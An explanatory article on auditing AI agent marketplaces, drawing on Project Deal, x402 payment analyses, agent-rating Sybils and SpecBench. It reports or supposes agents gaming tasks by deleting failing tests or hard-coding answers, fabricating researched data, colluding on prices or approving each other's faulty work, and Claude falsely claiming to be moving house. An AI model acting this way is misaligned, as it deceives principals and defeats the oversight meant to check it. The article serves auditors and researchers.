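# Auditing AI Agents' Transactions for Self-Dealing, Collusion and Gamed Tasks

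## What records do trading AI agents leave, and what would an auditor look for?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying, bidding or negotiating, toward a goal that someone has given it. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. Its operator is the party that controls it, and may also control many other agents under other names. Someone who runs an agent at home is both principal and operator, while a company may operate agents for thousands of principals. An agent economy consists of many agents trading goods, services or tasks with one another. An auditor searches the records of those dealings for agents that trade with themselves, work together to keep prices up, or satisfy the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. The auditor could be the marketplace, a principal who suspects that it has overpaid, or a regulator.

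Commerce by AI agents is still small. Mastercard's chief executive spoke of "early days" when presenting the company's third-quarter results, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026). The research firm eMarketer forecasts that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US retail purchases from end to end in 2026, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). An experiment gives a better view of a market with an agent on each side of every deal.

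### A purchase in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week classified market that the company ran among 69 of its San Francisco employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers shaped each agent's system prompt, its standing instructions. The agents then took turns in random order in a Slack channel, where they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. No human stepped in after the start. The agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods.

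Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, only one of which counted. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The comparison shows auditors what a market can look like when nobody set out to cheat. Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same buyer got the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Participants did not notice the disparity, and rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. Although this was a pilot among colleagues who had volunteered, it suggests that an auditor who waits for principals to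 complain will miss many of those who lost money, and that a lopsided price is weak evidence of misconduct.

The smallest deals are the easiest to follow. In one, an employee named Mikaela told Claude that it could buy itself one gift for under $5. An agent for a colleague, Shy, had listed 19 ping-pong balls. Mikaela's agent offered $3 and explained about the gift, and Shy's agent replied enthusiastically. Shy later brought the balls to the office, where Anthropic keeps them on Claude's behalf. Mikaela did not pay Shy directly. Anthropic gave each participant a gift card afterwards for their $100 budget, plus the price of what they had sold and minus the price of what they had bought.

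A sale like this one can leave seven kinds of evidence. The right-hand column gives the usual holder in ordinary commerce.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the principal asked for, and within what limits | The principal and the agent's operator |
| Offers, bids and prices | How the two sides arrived at the price | The marketplace |
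| Messages | What the agents told each other | The marketplace or messaging service, and each operator |
| Payment | Who paid whom, how much and when | Banks and card networks, or a public blockchain |
| Delivered goods or work | Whether the buyer got what it paid for | The seller and the buyer |
| Reasoning text (chain of thought) | What the model wrote to itself before acting | The operator or the model's developer |
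| Internal activity | Numerical traces that a classifier, or activation probe, can search for signs of deception | Whoever runs the model |

In Project Deal, a single company ran the interviews, the Slack channel, the model and the payout, so it could in principle compare nearly all of these records. But some records are weaker evidence than others. A message log reliably shows what an agent sent, but is poor evidence that the content was true. For example, when two agents in the same market arranged a free day out with an employee's dog, one excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into the role of a human writing online.

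In commercial deployments, the records of a single purchase are split among several companies. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet for shopping agents in November. The wallet shows the user the items, the total and the card, and asks for a face or fingerprint scan before each payment. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* adds that each approval creates a record of what the user authorised, that the card network issues a substitute card number for the purchase, and that the merchant remains responsible for delivery and returns. Quartz (2026) reported that under OpenAI's arrangement with Visa, OpenAI handles the browsing and buying while Visa handles authorisation and monitors for fraud. To reconstruct one purchase, an auditor therefore needs records from at least three companies, namely OpenAI, the card network and the merchant. The auditor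 can't substitute one company's record for another's, because an approved payment does not necessarily mean that an order exists, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* notes.

Several technical standards try to link the records of a transaction with cryptographic signatures. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which Google introduced, has a signed mandate and receipt for what the agent is buying and a linked pair for the payment. It describes how the parties can use these as evidence in a dispute. The companion commerce standard, UCP, requires the shopping platform's signature to cover the merchant's, so that a later change to either part would be detectable. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, would also store the agent's output as proof of the work.

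*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that these signatures are strong evidence for the facts they cover, but do not show that the signed cart matched what the person had asked for. In Project Deal, for example, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Valid signatures on that purchase would have proved only that it took place. The signatures also exist only where a merchant has adopted the system.

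*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) finds no common standard for the records of agents' transactions and proposes a single "envelope" that would bind together the mandate, the budget, the other party's identity, the quote, the payment and the delivery receipt. For agents that pass work to other agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the caller's identity, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome of every request, with a pointer to the task that led to it. Without that pointer, an auditor who finds a bad result at the end of a chain of five agents cannot tell which agent requested it.

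### Self-dealing, collusion and specification gaming

Self-dealing is trade in which one operator controls both sides while appearing to be two parties. For example, a seller of translations might open twenty accounts and have nineteen of them each hire the twentieth for a dollar and leave a five-star review. The seller gets all the money back. A stranger who then hires the top-rated translator pays for an unearned reputation, and honest translators lose the job. Accounts that look independent but have the same operator are called Sybil identities.

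Concealment is essential to the definition. In Project Deal, one company operated all 69 agents, and Claude acted for both buyer and seller in all 186 deals, so a crude test for common control would have flagged every deal. But nobody was dealing with themselves, because each agent served a different person with that person's own goods and budget, and everyone knew who ran the market.

Collusion is coordination, at someone else's expense, among agents that should act independently. If two agents selling bikes exchange messages and agree not to sell below $65, the collusion is explicit, and the message log records the agreement. It is tacit if they never mention prices but each has learned that the other will immediately answer any price cut with its own, so both stay at $65. Buyers lose the same amount either way, but tacit collusion leaves no agreement to find. Hadfield and Koh's survey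 *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites evidence from laboratory games and a real market that independent pricing algorithms can arrive at prices above the competitive level. Agents on one team can also collude against the team's goal, for example by approving each other's faulty work, at the expense of the principal they share.

Specification gaming means meeting the stated terms or checks of a task while defeating its purpose. A programming agent whose principal pays for code that passes every test can delete the tests that fail. The principal's money is then wasted, and anyone who later relies on the code also loses out. Hadfield and Koh compare this problem to the incomplete contracts that economists have long studied, because nobody can write down everything they want in a contract or an AI system's objective, and the omissions can be exploited. The second snowboard was probably a bad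 guess by an agent with only a short interview to go on, rather than gaming. But the sale would look the same in a payment record either way, so an auditor needs the instruction and some evidence of how the agent went about the task to tell which it was.

### Competitive prices, monopoly prices and error rates

An auditor needs benchmarks to judge whether sellers are charging too much. The usual floor is the competitive or Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone, and the usual ceiling is the price a monopolist controlling all the sellers would set.

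Take two agents that sell rival data reports. Each report costs $2 to make, and each agent sells 20 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) reports a day. A little calculus gives an agent's most profitable price as (24 + its rival's price) ÷ 4. If both follow that rule they end up at $8, where each sells 12 reports and earns $72. A monopolist who owned both would charge $11 for each, sell 9 of each, and earn $81 on each. A price index puts the observed price on this scale:

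index = (observed price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

A market price of $9.50 thus scores 0.5, halfway to monopoly.

High prices tend not to last without enforcement. With the same numbers, if one agent stays at $11 and the other cuts to $8.75, the one that cuts earns about $91 and the other about $61. Each has a reason to cut unless it expects its rival to respond by making the cut unprofitable, which is what economists mean by enforcement. Outside a simulation, the auditor has to estimate costs and demand, and an error in either shifts both ends of the scale. Prices also differ for reasons unrelated to collusion. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both sides had Opus, most likely because of haggling skill.

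Tests that search records for suspicious patterns, which competition authorities call screens, sometimes flag innocent cases. The share of innocent cases that a test flags is its false-positive rate. Even a low rate can leave an investigator with mostly innocent cases to review. For example, a marketplace might have 10,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to self-dealers. A test that catches 90 of the 100 and has a false-positive rate of 5% would also flag 495 of the 9,900 honest accounts, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts would belong to self-dealers.

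Researchers often report a different number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random guilty case a higher score than a random innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the cut-off for raising an alarm, but it also does not reflect how rare the guilty are. With ties counted as half, the yes-or-no test just described has a high AUROC of 0.925, yet more than four in five of its flags fall on honest accounts.

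A flag is therefore a reason to pull more records. To prove wrongdoing, an auditor has to rule out innocent explanations, such as that the two accounts belong to two friends, that costs rose for every seller in the same week, or that the agent misread its instructions. The evidence that can rule these out is often of a different kind from the evidence that raised the flag, and held by a different company.

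### The case for oversight infrastructure

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a position paper written mostly at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose an oversight system based on that difference. They classify agent economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how freely effects pass between them and the human economy. They argue that the world is on course for a highly permeable agent economy that nobody designed. In such an economy, exploitation that would stay inside a sealed experiment becomes fraud against real people. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading set off a sudden collapse of share prices, as a precedent for how fast such trouble can develop.

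Since people cannot follow dealings at that pace, Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight. Automated overseers watch the market in real time and flag anomalies that suggest fraud or manipulation. A second automated layer can temporarily freeze an account or transaction and gather the relevant data. Human experts review only the complex, novel or high-stakes cases. All three tiers depend on tamper-proof ledgers of what agents did and on audit trails in a standard format, because assigning blame requires knowing what caused the problem. The paper lists seven possible causes, including a faulty model, a malicious user, an attack by another agent, and misalignment that arises only from the agents' interaction. It argues that good records would make the question of liability tractable, but does not claim they would settle it.

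The paper reports no experiment, and its case for records is stronger than its case for automated overseers. The case for overseers depends on a volume of transactions that today's markets mostly lack. One person could read all 186 of Project Deal's negotiations in a few days, and a human still approves every ChatGPT Wallet purchase. That may change soon, since OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases outright within limits they set. The case for records doesn't depend on volume. Hadfield and Koh reach a similar view from law and economics. They observe that agents lack the identity and registration systems that courts and credit agencies rely on for people and firms, and that without robust record-keeping, agents might erase or falsify their own histories.

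Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent's controller prove they are a unique human being, to stop one party from posing as many and taking more than its share of a common resource. They also recommend cryptographic proofs that protect privacy by making it hard for observers to link an agent's activities over time. An auditor looking for self-dealing needs those links, so a market that fully adopted the second measure would have to decide who may recover them and on what grounds.

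## How do payment records reveal that an agent is trading with itself?

Payments on a public blockchain are the easiest agent records for an outsider to obtain. A blockchain is a ledger that anyone can read, with identical copies kept on many computers. Each transfer shows the sending wallet, the receiving wallet, the amount and the time, but not who controls either wallet. Opening a wallet costs nothing, so one operator can pose as a thousand customers. An auditor looking for self-dealing has to work out which wallets have the same operator, and then whether any of a seller's income came from outside that group.

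Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt so far to detect self-trading from payment records. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, they analyzed 136.7 million payments over a system called x402. They proved that about a fifth were fictitious and traced nearly two-thirds more to groups of linked wallets. Their estimate of how much genuine trade remains is far less certain, spanning two orders of magnitude.

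### Payer, relayer and operator

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, built x402 so that software could pay for things on the web without an account or a card. Suppose an agent requests a weather forecast that costs one cent from a seller's server. The server replies with the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price and the wallet to pay. The agent signs an authorisation to move one cent out of its wallet and repeats the request with the authorisation attached. Another company, the facilitator, checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network's processing fee, known as gas. The server then sends the forecast. The money is almost always USDC, a digital token that tracks the dollar.

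The blockchain records only the payment. The request and the forecast travel over the ordinary web, so an auditor who sees only the blockchain can't tell what the seller delivered, if anything.

Each payment involves three roles. The payer is the wallet that signed the authorisation. The relayer is the facilitator's wallet, which submits the payment and appears on the ledger as the transaction's sender. The operator, who may control hundreds of payer wallets, does not appear on the ledger.

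An auditor who confuses these roles will misread the market. On Base, the blockchain that Ling and colleagues studied, 129 relayer wallets submitted payments for 491,587 payer wallets. Nine of the relayers each carried between 3.24% and 3.26% of all payments. Ling and colleagues conclude that one company was spreading its traffic evenly over its own wallets, which an auditor could mistake for competition among nine firms. Grouping payer wallets by operator matters even more, because it takes the 112 busiest payer wallets to account for half of all payments, but only three operators.

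Nothing on the blockchain identifies a transfer as an x402 payment, so even counting the payments requires judgement. Ling and colleagues counted a transfer only if it carried the token's marker for a signed authorisation and one of 30 known facilitators had relayed it. Those transfers totalled $44.1 million. Over the same period, all transfers with the marker, whoever relayed them, totalled $772 million, and everything sent by any wallet that ever relayed one totalled $42.3 billion.

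### Signs of fake trade that honest agents share

Financial investigators call self-dealing "wash trading" and have developed filters for it on cryptocurrency exchanges and in markets for NFTs (unique digital collectibles). For example, the data platform Dune flags an NFT sale if the same two wallets also trade the item in the opposite direction, or if one wallet buys the same item three times. Dune cautions that some dealers buy and resell quickly for honest reasons. Filters like these also work only if the item returns to an earlier owner. An agent that buys a forecast receives data and does not send it back, so the auditor can trace only the payments.

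Ling and colleagues sort the older signs of wash trading into six groups. Two groups concern where the money ends up, including whether it moves in a closed loop and whether the trade has any economic substance. The other four are much weaker evidence when the honest buyers are also bots.

| Older sign of fake trade | Honest agents that show it too |
|---|---|
| One wallet supplied the first money for many buyers | A company or wallet provider funds all its agents from one treasury |
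| Payments are round or identical | A data service charges a fixed $0.001 per call |
| Buyers start together and pay at regular intervals | A business switches on a batch of agents that work to a schedule |
| Buyers deal with only one seller | An agent with a single job needs a single supplier |

Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*, published in February 2026, describes 30 new wallets that appeared on the Polygon blockchain on 18 January and made 1.93 million of the 2.10 million x402 payments in the period the research firm examined. Nearly every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address. The timing was synchronised, with each wallet making about 3,800 payments a day, around the clock, until activity dropped sharply on 1 February. The address belonged to AIsa, a platform that charges agents for each request for data from X and similar sites. The paper does not report who first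 funded the wallets. They may have been agents collecting data on a schedule, or bots that somebody ran to inflate the platform's figures. Four Pillars concluded that it could not tell which from the blockchain alone.

Payment timing is still of some use in detecting fictitious trade. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each wallet's payments cluster at one time of day, on a scale where 0 means a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for wallets that paid publicly advertised services and 0.08 for wallets whose trade was provably fictitious, presumably because people trigger many of the honest purchases while they are awake. The measure separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.85. But nobody has confirmed that the wallets paying advertised services were honest, and an honest agent that works through the night while its principal sleeps would look fake.

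A wallet used once and abandoned is less likely to belong to a bot, contrary to another common rule of thumb. Someone who sets up a fleet of wallets tends to keep using them. About 2% of the wallets in fictitious or linked trade were active on only one day, compared with 73% of all payers.

### Value closure, step by step

Auditors can still detect self-trading by checking whether the money ever reached an outsider. An honest x402 payment goes from the buyer to the seller, and the facilitator never sends it back. If the seller then sends its revenue to the wallet that funded its customers, it has made a transfer that no purchase requires. A group has value closure when all its money circulates this way and none of it leaves.

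This example uses invented amounts and six wallets, which belong to a treasury, three buyers (A, B and C), a seller, and an outsider with no connection to the rest. The treasury starts with $120, and the buyers and the seller start with nothing.

| Step | Transfer | Amount | Total held by the treasury, buyers and seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Treasury to A, B and C | $40 each | $120 |
| Purchases | A, B and C to the seller, in 9,000 payments of one cent | $30 each | $120 |
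| Sweep | Seller to treasury | $90 | $120 |

A public ranking would credit the seller with three customers, 9,000 sales and $90 of revenue. To test that, an auditor would:

1. Draw every transfer as an arrow between wallets. This includes the funding and the sweep, which are not purchases but show where the money came from and where it went.
2. Group the wallets. The treasury supplied the first money for A, B and C and for nobody else, and the seller has no other customers, so these five wallets form one group.
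3. Add up what left the group, which is nothing.
4. Classify each purchase by where its money ended up.

All 9,000 purchases are fictitious, and the operator still has its $120. The facilitator paid for the gas, which would have cost about $23 at the average that Ling and colleagues estimate.

If A also makes 100 one-cent payments to the outsider, the group is left with $119, so it is no longer closed. Ling and colleagues would classify those 100 payments as "unattributed", which means only that they could not link the recipient to the payer. The other 9,000 purchases would move from "fictitious" to "internal settlement", the tier for payments inside a linked group that is not fully closed. Ling and colleagues also divide a group's total payments by the number that end outside it, to measure how much internal traffic has inflated the count, which here gives 9,100 ÷ 100 = 91.

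A self-dealer can move 9,000 fake sales out of the provable "fictitious" tier by spending a dollar on something real. Ling and colleagues deliberately accept this limitation because it makes the sales that remain in the tier very hard to dispute. The tier therefore gives a minimum count of fake sales, and the true number is probably much higher.

### What the method found on Base

Ling and colleagues applied the test to every x402 payment on Base over 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

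| Tier | Share of 136.7 million payments | Value | Share of $44.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal settlement | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious payments were easy to identify because the payer and the recipient were the same wallet. Three wallets made 27.1 million such payments to themselves in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. The rest of the tier consists of four closed groups like the one in the example. Their sellers moved $779,489, none of it to outsiders.

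The largest group in the internal tier centres on an operator named lnpay. One funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main wallet and none to outside sellers. The main wallet received $415,765 and returned $408,848 (98.34%) to the funder. Because the remaining $6,917 went elsewhere, the payments count as internal rather than fictitious. In another large group, centred on an operator named t54, only 0.9% of 29.5 million payments reached anyone outside the group.

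People have an incentive to inflate payment counts on x402 because public sites rank services by the number of payments they complete, and some digital tokens are marketed on the system's growth. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers suspected a related motive on the prediction market Polymarket, where users may have wash traded to improve their chances of receiving a token the company had hinted at. On x402, facilitators, rather than the traders, paid the gas for all 136.7 million payments, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $355,583, with a plausible range of $96,000 to $554,000. When the largest facilitator began charging a fee per payment on 1 January 2026, daily volume fell by about 684,000 payments. Some of the big fleets were winding down in the same weeks, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

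Growth in the number of payments was also a poor guide to growth in customers. Between October and December 2025, active payer wallets fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while payments per wallet rose from 23 a month to 920.

### Why the range is so wide

Ling and colleagues put genuine, independent trade between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure is everything they could not prove fictitious, including the whole internal tier. The lower figure is the unattributed money that went to a seller listed in one public catalogue of x402 services, run by Coinbase.

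Nearly all of the gap comes from two unknowns. About $12.6 million went to wallets outside the payer's group that the catalogue does not list. Some of those wallets may belong to private services with real customers, and others to self-dealers who hid the links well. The other $7.4 million is the internal tier, where payments that look circular on the blockchain may involve real customers. Better analysis of the same ledger would do little to resolve either unknown, because the auditor needs evidence that someone asked for a service and received it, and that evidence is off the blockchain.

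Genuine trade could in principle be even smaller than the lower figure of $187,861. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that finding no link between a buyer and a listed seller does not prove that they are unrelated.

Ling and colleagues also trained a statistical model on human judgements of 438 wallets and applied it to the 457,400 payers in the unattributed tier. The model classed 88% of these payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. They rightly keep this figure out of their main results. The judges worked from summaries of each wallet's behaviour, and if they assumed that machine-like behaviour means fakery, the model learned the same assumption.

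The internal tier depends heavily on who funded whom, but a shared funder doesn't prove shared control. In the six-wallet example, the treasury could belong to a delivery company, the three buyers could be its agents, and the seller could be an independent weather service that keeps its $90. The ledger would show the same funding and purchases, and the only difference would be the missing sweep. Because all of this seller's customers trace back to one funder, the grouping rule could still put the seller in the company's group and count 9,000 honest sales as internal.

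Two precautions limit this problem. A funder counts as evidence only if it funds almost nobody outside one fleet, so customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange are not grouped together. Ling and colleagues also looked for a second sign in each group. The combined share of fictitious and internal payments falls from 84.98% to 72.38% if every group without a second sign is independent, and to 61.90% if only lnpay's group is independent.

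Some of these second signs are much stronger than others. For lnpay, the sign is the return of the money. For t54's group, the signs are that 70% of the payers became active on the same day and that t54's own website advertises the receiving wallet. An honest company launching a fleet of agents could produce both. Excluding t54's group would lower the 84.98% figure to 63.37%.

Ling and colleagues write that 84.98% of payments are "operators settling among their own addresses", but their definition of the internal tier leaves open whether each group has a single controller. They make no claim about anyone's intent. To document how legitimate providers fund agents from one treasury, they cite lnpay's own product page. That page is titled "AIsa Payment Gateway", so lnpay may well be the same platform that received the one-cent payments on Polygon. Their data do support the narrower finding that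 most x402 payments on Base cannot count as evidence of independent customers, whatever the operators were doing.

### Other estimates, and a filter nobody can check

The analytics firm Artemis publishes the best-known alternative estimates, which sort x402 payments into "real" and "gamed". Artemis does not disclose its full method, because self-dealers could use it to avoid detection. Levine says in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* that Artemis flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or cycle money between addresses, which sounds close to value closure.

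Published estimates of the share of payments that were gamed vary widely. Four Pillars reports an average of 63.94% between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, with a one-day peak of 90.21%. An article reposted by the exchange MEXC gives Artemis's figures as of December as 48% of payments and 81% of their value, while Vaughn, writing for Forkast, gives about 50% of payments. These estimates cover different periods, and the market was changing fast. They fall between the 21% that Ling and colleagues could prove fictitious and the 85% they found to be either fictitious or internal, but that range is so wide that most estimates would fall within it.

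Artemis's filter counted about 2.2 million payments on Polygon as "real" in the second half of January. Since 30 wallets made over 90% of the payments that Four Pillars found there, the filter must have accepted most of those wallets' payments. They may be real, but without the filter's rule, nobody outside Artemis can tell whether it had evidence of genuine demand or just lacked a test that would have excluded them.

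Visa, which paid for a joint report with Artemis, reports 109.6 million payments totaling $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026, after removing wash trades and tests. The average is therefore about 14 cents per payment, although Visa's page describes it as a fraction of a cent. The count is also hard to reconcile with the findings on Base. The unattributed payments there, plus every x402 payment that Ling and colleagues counted on the Solana blockchain, total only 70 million, and Polygon is too small to make up the difference. Artemis therefore probably treats as real many payments that Ling and colleagues place inside linked groups.

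Headline figures disagree mostly for reasons other than self-dealing. Levine, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, compared three numbers for the same 30 days. The x402 project's website reported $24 million, a count of payments on the blockchain gave about $3 million, and Artemis's filter for wash trades reduced that to $1.6 million.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) gives a newer estimate with rules that others can inspect. The analytics firm TRM Labs identified 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. It then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers, which left $25.62 million. These filters are easy to apply but also easy to evade. With 337 payer wallets, lnpay's fleet would apparently pass all of them, while an honest new seller with nine customers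 would be excluded.

Hodge then estimates that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remainder, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, came from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. The test assumes that an agent's payments vary in size, so it excludes any agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price. Hodge acknowledges that this may understate the total.

### Ratings from reviewers with a common funder

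Fake sales are often meant to build a seller's reputation, so an auditor also needs to know who wrote the seller's reviews. ERC-8004 is an open standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, so that agents can check an unfamiliar agent's record before dealing with it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

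The standard's only enforced rule against self-promotion is that an agent's registered owner and authorised operators cannot rate it. An owner can get around this just by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing where each reviewer's first money came from. If wallet 1 first funded wallet 2, and wallet 2 first funded wallet 3, reviewers using wallets 2 and 3 belong to the same funding tree. They classed reviewers who shared a tree as Sybils and recalculated every agent's score without them.

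| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings that flagged reviewers wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

One rating is often all it takes. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and 100 is the highest score allowed, the number of perfect scores needed to raise the average to a target *t* is

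*n* × (*t* − *m*) ÷ (100 − *t*), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings that average 85 would therefore need 4 × 5 ÷ 10 = 2 perfect scores to reach 90. Since most agents have very few ratings, the median agent on each blockchain needs only one perfect score. The real system doesn't cap ratings at 100, and it accepts negative numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Using the median instead of the average would stop this attack, but not a large number of ordinary-looking ratings.

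Hardly any of the ratings rest on evidence of a purchase. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% cite neither a payment nor a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone using the kind of payment that x402 uses. When a rating does cite a payment, nobody checks it, and flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of those ratings too.

The figures for Sybil reviewers deserve more caution than the rest because the flag rests on a shared first funder alone. Ling and colleagues point out that honest wallets often share a first funder too, so their method excludes exchanges. Xiong and colleagues' stated rule excludes funders that are smart contracts (programs that hold money on the blockchain), but not exchanges. It could therefore flag two strangers as Sybils because they bought their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange wallet. The paper does not report a false-positive rate, which would be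 difficult to measure without knowing who controls the wallets.

The reviewers' behaviour does support the flag in the cases that Xiong and colleagues examined closely. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings there. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of their ratings. On Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions, which is hard to explain innocently.

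Even so, showing that one operator wrote many reviews doesn't prove that an agent reviewed itself, because the method links reviewers to one another but not to the owner of the agent they rated. If the flagged reviewers were all working for the agents they rated, removing their ratings should lower those agents' scores. Among agents that still had ratings left, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, but it rose by 9.1 points on BSC and barely moved on Base. Also, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had not set a link to a description of what they do. Xiong and colleagues suggest that much of this activity is automated seeding of ratings across the registry. To show self-dealing in a particular case, an auditor would have to trace the reviewers' money to the agent's owner.

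Xiong and colleagues recommend capping each funder's influence, extending the ban on self-rating to every wallet that shares the owner's funding, and requiring each rating to cite a payment that the system can verify. The payment requirement would do little on its own because, as the fleets on Base show, a self-dealer can make millions of real payments to itself and get nearly all the money back. A verified payment supports a rating only if the money came from outside the seller's group, so the auditor still has to check value closure.

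### A marketplace with accurate books

Agoragentic, a small agent marketplace, has published an account of self-dealing that produced a false reputation through real payments. The account is unverified and parts of it are inconsistent. Its breakdown of the fake calls adds up to 6,052, but it reports a total of 6,039. It also says that misleading figures circulated "for weeks", although the marketplace had been open for less than two weeks.

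According to Agoragentic, the marketplace opened on 28 February 2026. On 2 March, an agent named Revenue Cell 27b3 listed 15 services at one cent per call. Over the next few hours, 30 buyer accounts appeared, including eight within 34 seconds, and bought only from Revenue Cell. They made 6,039 of the 6,281 calls the marketplace had recorded. These calls took the seller past the threshold of 100 successful calls for an "Audited" badge and made the marketplace seem to have 26 times as much business as it really did.

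Every entry in the ledger was correct. For each call, the system took one cent from the buyer, credited 0.95 cents to the seller and recorded both in a single step. No money went missing and no other user's balance changed. The mistake was treating each call as evidence of a satisfied customer, which a check for bookkeeping errors would not have caught. If the seller did control all 30 buyers, the campaign cost it about $3 in fees, plus a $5 deposit that it later forfeited. Because the fees left the seller's and buyers' accounts, these calls would probably count as internal rather than fictitious under the strict test on Base.

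Agoragentic had already written software to detect bursts of new accounts and sellers buying from themselves, but had not switched on the regular scan. It found the scheme in a manual audit with 22 database queries. As evidence of common control, it cites the timing of the accounts, their names ("BuyerX1" to "BuyerX8") and their lack of purchases from anyone else. This circumstantial case is strong, mostly because the operator made so little effort to hide, but Agoragentic does not report tracing the source of the buyers' money.

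Agoragentic now removes the 31 banned accounts from its public figures and runs the scan every five minutes. A more patient operator could try to evade the scan by opening accounts over several weeks and giving them ordinary names. The company says a next step would be requiring purchases from several distinct outside buyers before a seller can earn a badge. To enforce that, it would have to know which buyers are really distinct.

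## How can records show that an agent gamed its task instead of doing it?

The fake customers on Agoragentic's marketplace appear to have had the same operator as the seller, but an independent buyer can also pay for work that the seller never properly did. Suppose a firm hires an agent to write a program that copies figures from invoices into a spreadsheet, and agrees to pay $50 if the program passes tests on 20 sample invoices. The agent can see the tests, so it writes a program that recognises those 20 invoices and prints the expected answers. The program passes, and the firm's software releases the money. The payment record is accurate and the money went to a seller unconnected to the firm, but the program will fail on any other invoice.

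A record of acceptance shows only that the work passed some check. The check might be a set of automated tests, another agent's verdict, or a buyer clicking "complete", and a worker can sometimes satisfy any of these without doing the job. An auditor needs evidence that the worker could not prepare for, such as results on tests it never saw, a repeat of the work, an inspection of the goods, or refunds and complaints after buyers use what they bought.

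Redoing a small sample of the agent's work is often enough to catch made-up results. If an agent sells 1,000 addresses that it claims to have researched, but made up a tenth of them, a checker who looks up 20 at random has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one fake. If the agent made up only 2%, the chance falls to 33%. A wrong address may just be out of date, so the checker should look at whether the source the agent cited ever contained it.

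### Visible and hidden tests

Most research on specification gaming, which computer scientists often call reward hacking, concerns programming, where an auditor can easily write a second set of tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a 1,500-line reader for a common data format to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that it could run repeatedly. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. For a database, one test might combine two tables and another might group rows. Zhao and colleagues held back a second set of tests that used several features together, as a real query would. They measure gaming as

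gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

According to the specification the agents received, users would combine the features, so the hidden tests added no new requirements. Zhao and colleagues had a reference program for each task that passed both sets of tests, so it was possible to pass both.

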